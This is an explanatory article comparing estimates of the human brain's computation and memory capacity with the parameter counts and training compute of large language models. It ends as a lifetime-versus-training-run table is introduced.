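| Basis for scaling up | Brain ÷ retina | From Moravec's 10^9 | From the salamander network's 10^13 | From the primate network's 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 10^3 to 10^4 | 10^12 to 10^13 | 10^16 to 10^17 | 10^17 to 10^18 |
| Energy use | 4 × 10^3 | 4 × 10^12 | 4 × 10^16 | 4 × 10^17 |
| Mass or volume | 4 × 10^3 to 10^5 | 4 × 10^12 to 10^14 | 4 × 10^16 to 10^18 | 4 × 10^17 to 10^19 |
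| Synapses | 10^5 to 10^6 | 10^14 to 10^15 | 10^18 to 10^19 | 10^19 to 10^20 |

The choice of artificial system affects the estimate even more than the scaling factor. The networks use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much computation as Moravec's programs, and the functions that Moravec left out probably explain only part of the difference. The networks also do a harder task, because they must reproduce the spikes of individual cells, while Moravec's programs only have to find edges and movement. EfficientNet-B2, a compact image classifier, also suggests that the networks use more computation than vision requires. It can name the objects in ten colour pictures per second using about 10^10 FLOP/s, half of what the salamander network uses, although its pictures have 20 times as many pixels.

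The retina may also not be typical of the brain. It changes less with experience and has fewer feedback connections, so the same number of neurons elsewhere may do more computation. Moravec thought the opposite was more likely, because vision is so important that evolution may have packed unusually dense computation into the eye.

### Scaling up from the visual cortex

The same method works, in principle, for the part of the cortex that processes images. EfficientNet-B2 sorts photographs into 1,000 categories and includes the right answer in its top five guesses 95% of the time, which is roughly human level on that test. It uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture. People can recognise around ten images per second, so Carlsmith started from 10^10 FLOP/s and scaled up like this:

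brain FLOP/s = 10^10 × (extra computation needed to match human vision) ÷ (share of the brain doing the task)

The first area of the cortex to process visual signals, called V1, has perhaps 0.3 to 3% of the brain's neurons. The visual cortex as a whole has perhaps 1 to 10%. Only some of its activity goes into recognising objects, so Carlsmith tried three combinations:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
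| Extra computation to match human vision | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| Tissue doing the task | 10% of visual cortex | 1% of visual cortex | 1% of V1 |
| Share of the brain's neurons | 0.1 to 1% | 0.01 to 0.1% | 0.003 to 0.03% |
| Whole brain (FLOP/s) | 10^13 to 10^14 | 10^15 to 10^16 | 3 × 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 |

The extra computation is partly for higher-resolution input. The classifier receives about 150,000 numbers per picture, while the optic nerve has a million fibres, so this difference alone might require ten times as much computation. Classifiers of that time also performed poorly on unfamiliar pictures. Their performance fell by 40 to 45% on ObjectNet, a test set designed to remove the usual biases of such collections. BiT-L, which did better, used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith's factor of 1,000 is ten times larger still, and he says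 he more or less made that number up.

A little evidence about the share of tissue comes from Cadena and colleagues (2019), who recorded from neurons in monkey V1. In about half of the neurons, the picture on the screen accounted for a fair amount of the variation in firing, 28% on average. A network trained to classify images could predict about half of that variation. Multiplying the three figures gives 7% of V1's activity, so an estimate of 1% looks cautious. But predicting some of a region's activity isn't the same as doing that share of its work. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow replaces, where even "at least a millionth" may not be a sensible answer.

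The choice of task also makes a large difference. EfficientDet-D7, which finds and locates several objects in a picture, uses 300 times as much computation per picture as EfficientNet-B2. Starting from that model would raise the middle estimate to between 3 × 10^17 and 3 × 10^18. Starting from speech gives much lower estimates. Eric Drexler matched a speech recogniser that uses 10^9 FLOP/s to at least 0.1% of the brain, which gives 10^12 or less. He matched a translation system to 1% of the brain, which gives 10^13. AI Impacts (2015), a research project that collects such estimates, quotes Drexler's conclusion that computers with about 10^15 FLOP/s exceed the brain's basic functional capacity.

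The same difficulty arises with a newer model. Llama 3 405B would need about 2.4 × 10^12 FLOP/s to produce text at the pace of speech, about three tokens per second. The estimate for the whole brain would be 2.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s if the model replaced 1% of the brain and 2.4 × 10^13 if it replaced 10%, and nobody knows which percentage is closer. Models that reason at length before they answer also use far more computation for each word the user sees.

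The overlap between the visual cortex estimates and Carlsmith's count of synapses and spikes is weak evidence for that range, because with inputs this uncertain the two were very likely to overlap. The visual cortex estimates do make it somewhat less likely that the range is far too low. Getting well above 10^17 by this method would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the computation needed to match 1% of V1.

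### What the laws of physics allow

A limit on the brain's computation might come from its energy supply. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing information always costs some energy. Suppose that a memory cell holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Erasing it means setting it to 0, whatever it held before, so the number of possible states falls from two to one. Entropy is Boltzmann's constant, k, times the natural logarithm of the number of possible states, so the cell loses k × ln 2 of entropy. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't let total entropy fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much. An amount of heat Q entering surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q/T. The smallest possible amount of heat is therefore:

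Q = k × T × ln 2

At body temperature, 310 kelvin, Landauer's formula gives a minimum of (1.38 × 10^-23) × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10^-21 joules per bit erased. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second. Sandberg's *Energetics of the brain and AI* (2016) gave a limit of 1.6 × 10^22, using 1.3 × 10^-21 joules per bit, which the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm instead of a natural one. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), one of the interviews behind Carlsmith's study, the physicist pointed out that Landauer's formula covers only two equally likely states and surroundings at a single temperature, and that other conditions need other formulas.

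This limit applies to bit erasures, and converting it to FLOP/s requires assuming that a computer needs no more than one FLOP for each bit the brain erases. Carlsmith splits this assumption into two claims, that a useful step of computation in the brain erases at least one bit and that one FLOP is enough to do the work of that step.

The first claim could be false, because a computation doesn't have to erase anything. Someone who adds 58 and 23 can't recover those numbers from the answer, 81, alone, but can if they also keep the 23, so no information is lost. In theory, programmers can rewrite any computation in reversible steps like this, using some extra memory and time. Paul Christiano suggested that if evolution had found physical mechanisms for such steps, brains might have relied on them from the start. In that case, the number of bits erased wouldn't limit the amount of computation.

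The brain's parts seem to waste far too much energy to compute reversibly. A cortical spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, each of which releases about 25 times k × T, so one spike takes nearly 90 billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. A reversible computer would have to avoid almost all such losses. The physicist Jared Kaplan thought this unlikely in anything as large and warm as a brain cell, especially as neurons rely on diffusion, which always increases entropy. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, also a physicist, expected the brain to compute far less than the limit allows, because most of the entropy in a cell comes from processes unrelated to computation, such as maintenance. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, was less sure and thought that some of the brain's processes might be nearly reversible.

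A more direct argument is based on ATP and doesn't need Landauer's formula. Twenty watts can supply at most about 2 × 10^20 molecules of ATP per second. If the brain needs at least one molecule to do the work of a FLOP, roughly 10^20 FLOP/s is enough to match it. Christiano was very confident that it needs at least ten, which would lower the limit to 2 × 10^19. This argument depends on a judgement about how cells work, but it is probably still the better one, because the Landauer limit depends on a similar judgement: the main reason to trust it is that cells waste energy.

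*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) concludes, from the shapes of neurons and the number of ions that move during a spike, that the cortex computes at the Landauer limit and so is not wasteful. In *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, William Levy and Victoria Calvert found that a neuron's efficiency is about 10^8 times worse than the ideal. Much of this gap comes from what each paper counts as computation. The first treats events as small as the movement of single protons inside ion channels as possible elementary operations. The huge number of such events doesn't show that each one does a separate piece of useful work.

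### What the brain spends its energy on

Estimates based on how much energy the brain's signals use are much lower than the physical limits. In 1989 Ralph Merkle based one on the spikes that travel along insulated axons by jumping from one gap in the insulation to the next. Each jump uses about 5 × 10^-15 joules, so 10 watts could power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second. Merkle guessed that the number of operations at synapses was similar, and estimated 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second.

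Karlheinz Meier's energy budget, which *Energetics of the brain and AI* also describes, assigns all of the brain's 20 watts to signalling. Ten watts go to 100 billion neurons, each firing once per second at 10^-10 joules per spike. The other 10 watts go to 10^15 synapses, each receiving one signal per second at 10^-14 joules. This leaves nothing for other tasks, such as making proteins and fats, which together take 40% of the brain's energy by a loose estimate. Meier also assumed the firing rate, so the budget shows at most that the brain has enough power for about 10^15 synaptic signals per second, not that it sends that many.

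More detailed estimates differ on where the energy goes, partly because they use different categories. Jan Karbowski concluded in *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) that synapses use most of the cortex's energy, often close to 90% or more. Levy and Calvert's estimate of 0.1 watts for computation in the cortex conflicts with this less than it seems to, because they count the release of chemicals at synapses as communication. Their first draft, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), gave 0.2 watts for computation and a little over 20 times as much for communication, while the later version gave 0.1 watts and 35 times as much.

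If only the 0.1 watts counts, the Landauer limit for the cortex falls to about 3 × 10^19 erasures per second. Even that is probably far too high an estimate of what the cortex does. Karbowski calculated that the primate cortex uses 160,000 to 280,000 molecules of ATP per second for each synapse, enough energy to erase several million bits, but at Lennie's firing rate a spike reaches each synapse only about once every six seconds.

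### Counting the traffic

Moving data often limits a computer more than arithmetic does. According to figures in *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*, adding two 32-bit numbers on a chip takes about 20 femtojoules, while fetching them from memory can take 1.3 nanojoules, roughly 64,000 times as much. If the brain has a similar bottleneck, the amount of data it moves may be a better basis for comparison than the amount of arithmetic it does.

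Engineers measure this kind of performance in traversed edges per second, or TEPS. The computer builds a large random graph, which is a set of points joined by lines called edges. Starting from one point, it visits all the neighbours, then all of their neighbours, and so on. Its score is the number of edges it follows per second. Grace (2015), in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*, applied the measure to the brain by treating neurons as points, synapses as edges, and a spike crossing a synapse as one traversal:

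(1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes per second) = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS

The supercomputer Sequoia had the highest score on this benchmark in 2015, at 2.3 × 10^13. The brain's estimated score ranged from about the same to thirty times higher.

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* stresses that this holds only under several assumptions. One is that the relevant communication is between neurons rather than inside them, which would be wrong if much of the computation happens in dendrites. The calculation also uses the firing rate in place of the rate at which synapses pass on signals, although many spikes that reach a synapse release no neurotransmitter. Finally, following an edge is harder for a computer than for a brain, because the computer has to look up the next node in memory and check whether it has already visited it, while a spike travels along an axon to the same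 synapses every time.

AI Impacts then converted TEPS into FLOP/s. Eight leading supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s, or about 500 FLOP per edge traversed. At that ratio, the brain's traffic corresponds to between 9 × 10^15 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. This result isn't independent of Carlsmith's count, because both multiply synapses by firing rates. The main difference is that Carlsmith allows 1 to 100 FLOP for signalling per spike at a synapse, while AI Impacts allows about 500. The 500 figure comes from how engineers built supercomputers and changes with chip design.

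Christiano compared the brain's communication with that of a single V100 chip. Allowing about 10 bits per spike, he estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second over short distances and 10^9 over long ones. The V100 moves 10^12 within the chip and 3 × 10^11 to other chips. If a system's computation tends to scale with its communication, the brain does no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s. Carlsmith, who hadn't checked these figures, noted that comparing memory instead gives a higher estimate. At one byte per synapse, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to store the brain's synaptic weights, and together those chips could do 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s.

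### Why the estimates differ

AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* reports published estimates from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOP/s. Estimates for simulating the brain at the level of single molecules are higher. The table gives the main estimates from all methods. A "sufficient amount" is the computation a particular model or program would need, if it works as hoped.

| Estimate | FLOP/s | Kind of figure | Assumption that moves it most | What that assumption is about |
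|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's count of synapses and spikes | 10^13 to 10^17 | Sufficient amount | FLOP per spike at a synapse | Biology |
| Carlsmith's overall judgement | 10^15 | Best guess at a sufficient amount | Simple neuron models are good enough | Biology |
| Kurzweil's count of connections | 2 × 10^16 | Best guess | 200 calculations per second at each connection | Biology |
| Current brain simulations (Schons) | 10^17 to 10^18 | Sufficient amount | Modellers' present methods are necessary | Engineering |
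| Sandberg and Bostrom's emulation levels | 10^15 to 10^43 | Sufficient amount | Level of detail to copy | Question and biology |
| Markram's molecular simulation | 4 × 10^29 | Sufficient amount | Molecules need modelling | Question and biology |
| Beniaguev and colleagues' network, scaled up | 2 × 10^21 | Sufficient amount | Each cell's output needs precise prediction | Question |
| Dettmers's convolutional model | 10^21 | Sufficient amount, though he called it a lower bound | Dendrites work like convolutional filters | Biology |
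| Moravec's retina calculation | 10^14 | Best guess | Brain does 100,000 times the retina's work | Biology |
| Networks that predict retinal spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | Sufficient amount | Matching spikes, not just the task | Question |
| Image classifier and visual cortex | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Best guess | Share of the brain that the classifier replaces | Question and biology |
| Drexler's speech and translation comparisons | 10^12 to 10^13 | Best guess | Share of the brain that the program replaces | Question and biology |
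| Merkle's energy calculation | 10^13 to 10^16 | Best guess | One operation per jump along an axon | Biology |
| ATP supply | 10^20 | Upper bound | A FLOP's worth of work takes at least one ATP | Biology |
| Landauer limit | 7 × 10^21 | Upper bound | One FLOP replaces each erased bit | Biology |
| Traffic compared with a V100 | 10^14 or less | Best guess | Computation keeps pace with communication | Engineering |
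| Traffic compared with supercomputers | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | Best guess | About 500 FLOP per edge | Engineering |

Better counts of synapses and spikes could settle some of these disagreements. Experiments on living neurons could show how much dendrites compute, or how many chemical quantities a synapse needs to learn. Answering these biological questions could still change an estimate by a factor of a thousand or more.

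The largest gaps arise instead because the estimates are for different tasks. Moravec's 10^14 and the 2 × 10^21 from Beniaguev and colleagues' network differ by a factor of 20 million, but they could both be right. Moravec wanted a program that does the brain's job, while the network has to predict what a single cell will do in each millisecond. Both figures are below the Landauer limit's ceiling of 7 × 10^21, so the limit rules out neither. The emulation figures, from about 10^18 upwards, are therefore the relevant ones for copying a particular person's brain. For a machine that only has to do what people can do, 10^13 to 10^17 is the better range, though there is still little evidence for it.

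## How much information a brain stores

Estimates of the memory a computer would need to match a brain range from about 10^9 bits, which would fit on a CD, to about 5 × 10^15 bits, or roughly 600 terabytes. They differ so much mainly because they measure different quantities, which can be divided into three kinds, each no larger than the one before. Physical capacity is what the brain's synapses could hold if all were fully used. Learned information is what experience has actually stored there. Demonstrable information is the part of this that a person can show in behaviour, for instance by answering questions.

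### What a synapse could hold

The strength of a synapse can vary continuously, but the amount of information a synapse can store depends on how precisely the brain can set that strength. If the brain typically missed the intended strength by 50%, it couldn't reliably use two strengths that differed by 10% to store different information.

Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, used a natural experiment to measure this precision. Occasionally one axon makes two synapses on the same dendrite. Both receive the same spikes and sit on the same stretch of the receiving cell, so any rule that adjusts strength according to past activity should give them the same strength. The difference between them therefore shows how imprecise the adjustment is.

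The team used electron microscope images to reconstruct, in three dimensions, a block of rat hippocampus, a region that helps to form new memories. The block measured 6 × 6 × 5 thousandths of a millimetre and contained 449 synapses. The researchers measured the heads of the dendritic spines, because larger heads go with stronger synapses. With data from two more rats, they had 17 usable pairs of spines in which both spines were on the same dendrite and had synapses with the same axon. The two heads in a pair were nearly the same size, with a standard deviation that was typically 8.3% of their mean, and small spines matched as closely as large ones. When one axon had synapses on two different dendrites, the spine heads were no more alike in size than those of spines picked at random.

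The largest heads had 60 times the volume of the smallest. Bartol and colleagues calculated how many different sizes fit into that range if an observer has to tell neighbouring sizes apart 69% of the time, a common threshold in research on perception. With an error of 8.3%, each size must be about 17% larger than the one before:

number of sizes = log(60) ÷ log(1.17) ≈ 26

bits per synapse = log2(26) ≈ 4.7

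A stricter threshold of 76% gives 23 sizes and 4.5 bits, so the choice of threshold hardly matters. The range of sizes matters much more, as the same group showed when it revised the method. Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, sorted 288 spine heads from the original block into bins by size. Each bin was as wide as the typical difference within a pair, which they estimated at 12% from ten pairs. They needed 24 bins. A synapse could store 4.59 bits if every size were equally common, and 4.1 bits with the frequencies they found.

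The older method counted sizes that no spine in the sample had. When Samavat and colleagues added one very large spine from another study, the older method's count jumped to 39, while the new method's count rose only from 24 to 25. The new count still has a standard error of more than 5 because it is based on so few pairs.

*Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* gives lower figures of 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammalian brains and 2.7 to 2.8 bits for the rat hippocampus. It attributes the difference to the method of estimating information. The number of bits can also change within one animal. In *Long-Term Potentiation Produces a Sustained Expansion of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity*, stimulating a pathway into the rat hippocampus in a way that strengthens synapses increased the range of distinguishable strengths.

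Multiplying 4.7 bits by 10^14 to 10^15 synapses gives about 5 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 bits for the whole brain. Using 2.7 bits instead would lower both ends by about 40%. This estimate assumes that spines in one part of a rat's brain are typical of all human synapses, including those not on spines, that experience sets each synapse's strength independently, and that the rest of the brain can use the differences in strength.

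Both synapses in a pair store the same value, which violates the assumption that synapses are independent. But the original block had only about ten such pairs among 287 complete spines, so this duplication would reduce the total by about 4%. The true reduction is probably larger, because an axon and a dendrite can connect again outside such a small block.

Reading a synapse's strength precisely takes many spikes. Bartol and colleagues calculated that at a synapse that releases its chemical only 10% of the time, about 1,300 spikes must arrive before the average response settles to within 8.3%. That takes 22 minutes at one spike per second, and more than two hours at Lennie's estimated rate for the cortex. They used this calculation to show how long a synapse must average its activity to set its size that precisely. It also means that a single spike can't convey 4.7 bits to the next neuron.

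*Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* distinguishes between the information an ideal observer could read directly from the synapses and the information a network can store and reliably retrieve. The ideal observer could read information from a synapse's location as well as its strength. If a new synapse could connect to any of 1,000 neurons, the choice of neuron would store another 10 bits, twice as much as the synapse's strength does.

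The amount a network can recall can be far less than 4.7 bits per connection. In a Hopfield network, a simple model of associative memory, N neurons can store and recall about 0.14 × N random patterns of N bits each. This takes about N² connections, so each stores only about 0.14 bits, a thirtieth of 4.7. Nobody knows the equivalent figure for a brain. Neuroscientists have a well-developed theory of the information in neurons' firing, but according to *Quantifying information stored in synaptic connections rather than in firing activities* (2026), they had no comparable theory for the information in connections. The paper proposes one, which so far covers only simple networks.

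### What people can show they remember

The psychologist Thomas Landauer avoided these problems by measuring how much people remembered. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, describes Landauer's 1986 method, which treated memory as a telephone line from the past to the future and compared the information that went in with the information that came out. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words, short passages of music and nonsense syllables, then took a test between a few minutes and a few days later. Many of the questions were true-or-false or multiple choice, so even a vague memory could help. Comparing these people's scores with those of people who had never seen or heard the material removed the effect of guessing and general knowledge.

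Researchers can use information theory to convert such scores into bits. Suppose that people who have seen the material answer 75% of true-or-false questions correctly, while everyone else gets 50%. Each answer then carries about 0.19 bits of information from memory, compared with one bit if they were always right. Dividing the total number of bits by the study time gives a rate of learning.

Landauer found that people remembered about two bits per second, whether they were memorising words, pictures or music. Over 10^9 seconds, or about thirty years, that adds up to 2 × 10^9 bits, or 250 megabytes. Merkle thought the lifetime estimate was probably accurate only to within a factor of ten.

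Landauer's total could be too high, because the longest delays were only a few days and people forget much of what they learn over decades. They also spend most of their lives not trying to memorise anything. It could also be too low, because the tests didn't cover skills such as riding a bicycle, and some people clearly remember more. Kim Peek, an American with an extraordinary memory, reportedly knew about 9,000 books by heart. If a book has a million letters, and good compression reduces English to about one bit per letter, those books come to 9 × 10^9 bits. Landauer's total therefore isn't a limit on what a brain can remember. When *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities* (1988) responded to this work, Landauer made the same distinction in the title of his reply, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

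A narrower estimate suggests that Landauer's rate of two bits per second is more than enough for learning a language. In *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, Mollica and Piantadosi (2019) added up what an English speaker has to know about sounds, words, meanings, word frequencies and grammar. Their best guess for an average adult was 12.5 million bits. Spread over 18 years, that is about 1,900 bits a day, which would take 16 minutes at Landauer's rate.

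### Why capacity is so much larger

The synapses' estimated capacity is between 200,000 and 2 million times Landauer's total. Redundancy almost certainly explains part of the gap. Synapses often fail to pass on a spike, and neurons die, so a memory that depended on a single synapse would soon be lost. If several neighbouring synapses must be active together to have any effect, as in one theory of pyramidal cells, each working connection might need about ten synapses.

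The brain may also need many copies of the same information because its synapses both store information and do the calculating. A computer can fetch one number from memory and use it in a thousand calculations, whereas a brain might need a thousand synapses, each holding its own copy. Ten synapses per connection, a thousand copies and the thirtyfold loss in a Hopfield network would multiply to 300,000, about the size of the gap. But the thousand copies are a guess, and some of these factors may overlap.

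Skills that memory tests miss probably explain only a small part of the gap between what people remember and what the brain could store. To fill the low estimate of the brain's capacity, 5 × 10^14 bits, in thirty years, a person would have to learn about 500,000 bits every second, day and night. Artificial systems give a rough idea of how much information skills require. Reasonably good programs for recognising speech, picking out objects in images or controlling a robot can each fit into less than a gigabyte, or 8 × 10^9 bits. Ten such programs would take up at most 8 × 10^10 bits, about a six-thousandth of that capacity. Human sight and movement are more versatile than these programs, but they would need thousands of times as much stored information to explain the gap.

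Some of the capacity may be spare. A network with more parameters than it needs to store its knowledge can learn better from limited data, and extra synapses may help the brain in the same way. For example, the brain might keep faint traces of many possible patterns until experience shows which are real. Those traces would take up space but never appear in a memory test. This could explain a large difference between capacity and useful knowledge, though needing only one part in 100,000 of the capacity for knowledge would be extreme.

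### How much a language model stores

Researchers can measure a model's memory more directly than a person's because they control all of its training data. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li generated biographies of imaginary people with randomly chosen birthdays, birthplaces, universities and employers. Because these facts were random, they could not be guessed from general knowledge, and the researchers knew exactly how many bits they contained. Models of different sizes trained on the biographies stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times.

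In 2025 John Morris and colleagues used strings of random symbols instead. These strings contain no patterns, so a model can get better at predicting them only by memorising them. The team measured how much the trained model shortened a description of the strings. As they increased the data, the information stored in each model rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the capacity only from about 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter.

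By these measurements, Llama 3 405B can store between 8 × 10^11 and 1.5 × 10^12 bits, an eighth to a quarter of the 6.5 × 10^12 bits its parameters occupy. Both experiments used random data, so they measure how much a model can memorise, not how much of its capacity ordinary text fills or how much it uses for skills such as reasoning.

Language models offer another way to estimate how much people learn. Perhaps a tenth of the cortex mainly stores the sort of information that a language model has, such as grammar, vocabulary, celebrity gossip and facts about insects. GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2020, might compress to 100 gigabytes, or about 10^12 bits. If it holds 100 times as much of this information as one person does, a person has about 10^10 bits of it. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds about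 10^11 bits.

That estimate is only one bit for every thousand synapses, at the lowest synapse count. To reach it, a person would still have to learn 100 bits per second for thirty years, which is fifty times Landauer's rate. Measurements of bits per parameter give GPT-3 a capacity of 3.5 × 10^11 to 6.3 × 10^11 bits, which supports the compressed size assumed for it. The comparison between GPT-3's knowledge and a person's is much less certain. If GPT-3 held only ten times as much as a person, the estimate would rise to 10^12 bits.

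The argument also assumes that GPT-3 stored everything that human language ability requires. How much storage that ability requires is the hardest part of the question, so the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion. GPT-3 wrote fluently but couldn't do many things that an educated adult can. If that was because it lacked stored knowledge, people might store far more than 10^11 bits, but the estimate could still be right if GPT-3 instead lacked a better way of learning or reasoning.

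Smaller recent models are evidence for the second explanation. Qwen3-8B has about a twentieth of GPT-3's parameters and does far better on most tests of reasoning, although at 3.6 bits per parameter it can hold only about 3 × 10^10 bits. So a lack of storage capacity doesn't explain most of GPT-3's failures. This doesn't show how much storage a person's abilities need, but it makes an estimate of 10^11 bits more believable than it would have been in 2020.

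### Whether one synapse equals one parameter

People often treat a synapse as the brain's equivalent of a parameter. By that measure, even the lowest estimate of the brain's synapse count gives it about 250 times as many parameters as Llama 3 405B. The comparison is sound because a synapse and a weight both determine how strongly one unit affects another, learning changes both, and both far outnumber the units they connect.

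The storage figures of roughly 3 to 5 bits per synapse and 2 to 3.6 bits per parameter are similar in size but measure different things. The synapse figure is the number of bits needed to describe a synapse's strength, while the parameter figure is the information the whole model stores, averaged over its parameters. The equivalent of the 4.7-bit estimate for a synapse is the 16 bits that a parameter usually occupies.

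A 16-bit number has 65,536 possible values, compared with about 26 for a synapse, but this difference in precision matters less than it seems because a trained model can do without most of those values. Allen-Zhu and Li rounded each parameter of their models to 8 bits and found that the models still stored 2 bits per parameter. The Chinese company Moonshot stored most of the weights at 4 bits when it released Kimi K2, an open model with about a trillion parameters. A 4-bit weight has only 16 possible values, fewer than a synapse seems to have.

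Weight sharing is a bigger problem for comparing synapses with parameters. A convolutional network can use one filter to find edges everywhere in an image. A 3 × 3 filter applied at every point of a 224 × 224 image has only 9 parameters, but they set the strengths of about 450,000 connections. The brain can't copy the strength of one synapse to another, so each patch of the visual cortex has to learn, or inherit, its own edge detectors. Counting synapses there therefore greatly overstates how many parameters an artificial network would need.

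Weight sharing doesn't distinguish models from every part of the brain equally. A person reading a text uses the same synapses for one word after another, much as a language model uses the same weights for every token. The visual cortex is only about a fifth of the cortex, so sharing weights across the visual field can't explain most of the difference between the number of synapses in a brain and the number of weights in a model.

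Synapses and parameters keep their information while inactive, so total parameters are the right count for storage. Sparse activity therefore matters much less for storage than for computation. Allen-Zhu and Li tested a model with 32 experts that used less than 9% of its parameters for each token, and a dense model stored only about 1.3 times as much per parameter.

The brain's wiring is also sparse, with each neuron connecting to only a tiny fraction of the others. A dense layer in a neural network has a weight for every possible pair of units, including pairs that hardly affect each other. In the brain, which neurons are connected can itself store information, so in this respect a synapse may hold more than one parameter does.

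Anthropic, OpenAI and Google don't publish the sizes of their largest models, so any comparison with them depends on estimates. The largest training runs behind the models of 2026 probably took about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. A sparse model with eight total parameters for each active one seems to be compute-optimal, meaning that it makes the best use of its training compute, at about 120 tokens per active parameter. The training rule then gives:

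6 × active parameters × (120 × active parameters) = 1.3 × 10^27

The solution is about 1.3 trillion active parameters, which implies about 10 trillion in total. The total would be about 28 trillion with 240 tokens per active parameter and thirty total parameters for each active one, a ratio close to Kimi K2's. That is roughly the largest model that two racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips could hold at 4 bits per parameter, if half their memory were free for it. Elon Musk has said that his company xAI was training models with 6 trillion and 10 trillion parameters, which fits the lower estimate. The table uses 10 trillion, which could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

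| | Human brain | Llama 3 405B | Largest models of 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses or total parameters | 10^14 to 10^15 | 4 × 10^11 | 10^13 |
| Physical capacity in bits | 3 × 10^14 to 5 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^13, at 8 bits per parameter |
| Information it can store and retrieve, in bits | Unknown | 8 × 10^11 to 1.5 × 10^12 | 2 × 10^13 to 4 × 10^13 |
| Information learned, in bits | 10^9 to 10^12 | Unknown | Unknown |

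The brain still has 10 to 100 times as many connections as these models. But the models have room for at least 20 times as much information as the highest estimate of what a person learns, and 10,000 times as much as Landauer's estimate. So storing more knowledge than a model probably isn't why people need most of their synapses.

If computing hardware develops as expected, the largest models could have more than 200 trillion parameters by 2028, which is more than the lowest estimate of the number of synapses in a human brain. Their size still couldn't be usefully compared with a brain's, because nobody knows whether one parameter is equivalent to one synapse or a thousand.

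## The computation of a human lifetime and of a training run

To compare a person with a trained model, the brain's rate has to become a total. Eighteen years last 5.7 × 10^8 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, Carlsmith's best guess at a sufficient rate, that gives:

10^15 FLOP/s × 5.7 × 10^8 seconds = 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP

A 32-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would have performed 10^24 FLOP in that time, the figure behind Ajeya Cotra's "lifetime anchor" for forecasting AI. Carlsmith's full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s gives 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP by the same age. Dettmers calculated a rate of roughly 10^21 FLOP/s, which would give 10^30 FLOP over the same 32 years.

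### The size of training runs

The compute used to train notable AI models has grown more than fourfold a year since 2010, according to a database kept by the research institute Epoch AI. Among the leading language models, it has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP in 2020, and training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

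The growth hasn't been smooth. Each new GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, and Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* points out that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue this pattern. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5.

Few of these numbers come from the companies. Inflection AI reported a total for Inflection-2, and Meta published enough about Llama 3 405B for anyone to calculate one. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from the training hardware and the length of the run. For models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it inferred the compute from test scores, using curves that relate scores to compute for models whose developers had disclosed more. When Epoch tried this method on models with a known total, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and it overestimated DeepSeek-V2 by a factor of 4.6. Epoch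 has also published inconsistent figures for GPT-4.5, with 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP in one list and 2.1 × 10^26 in another.

OpenAI hasn't published how much computation it used to train GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 calculations (FLOP). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the training run was the company's first on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do the arithmetic, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* (2026).

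Those two numbers are consistent. Each chip of this kind can do about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s at its peak, so 100,000 of them working at 40% of peak would do 10^20 FLOP/s and reach 10^27 FLOP in 116 days. The real duration and efficiency aren't public, and the total could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. The total is close to the 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP assumed above for the largest models of 2026.

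### When training runs passed a lifetime

The next table gives the first model in Epoch's database to exceed each lifetime total, with its date of publication.

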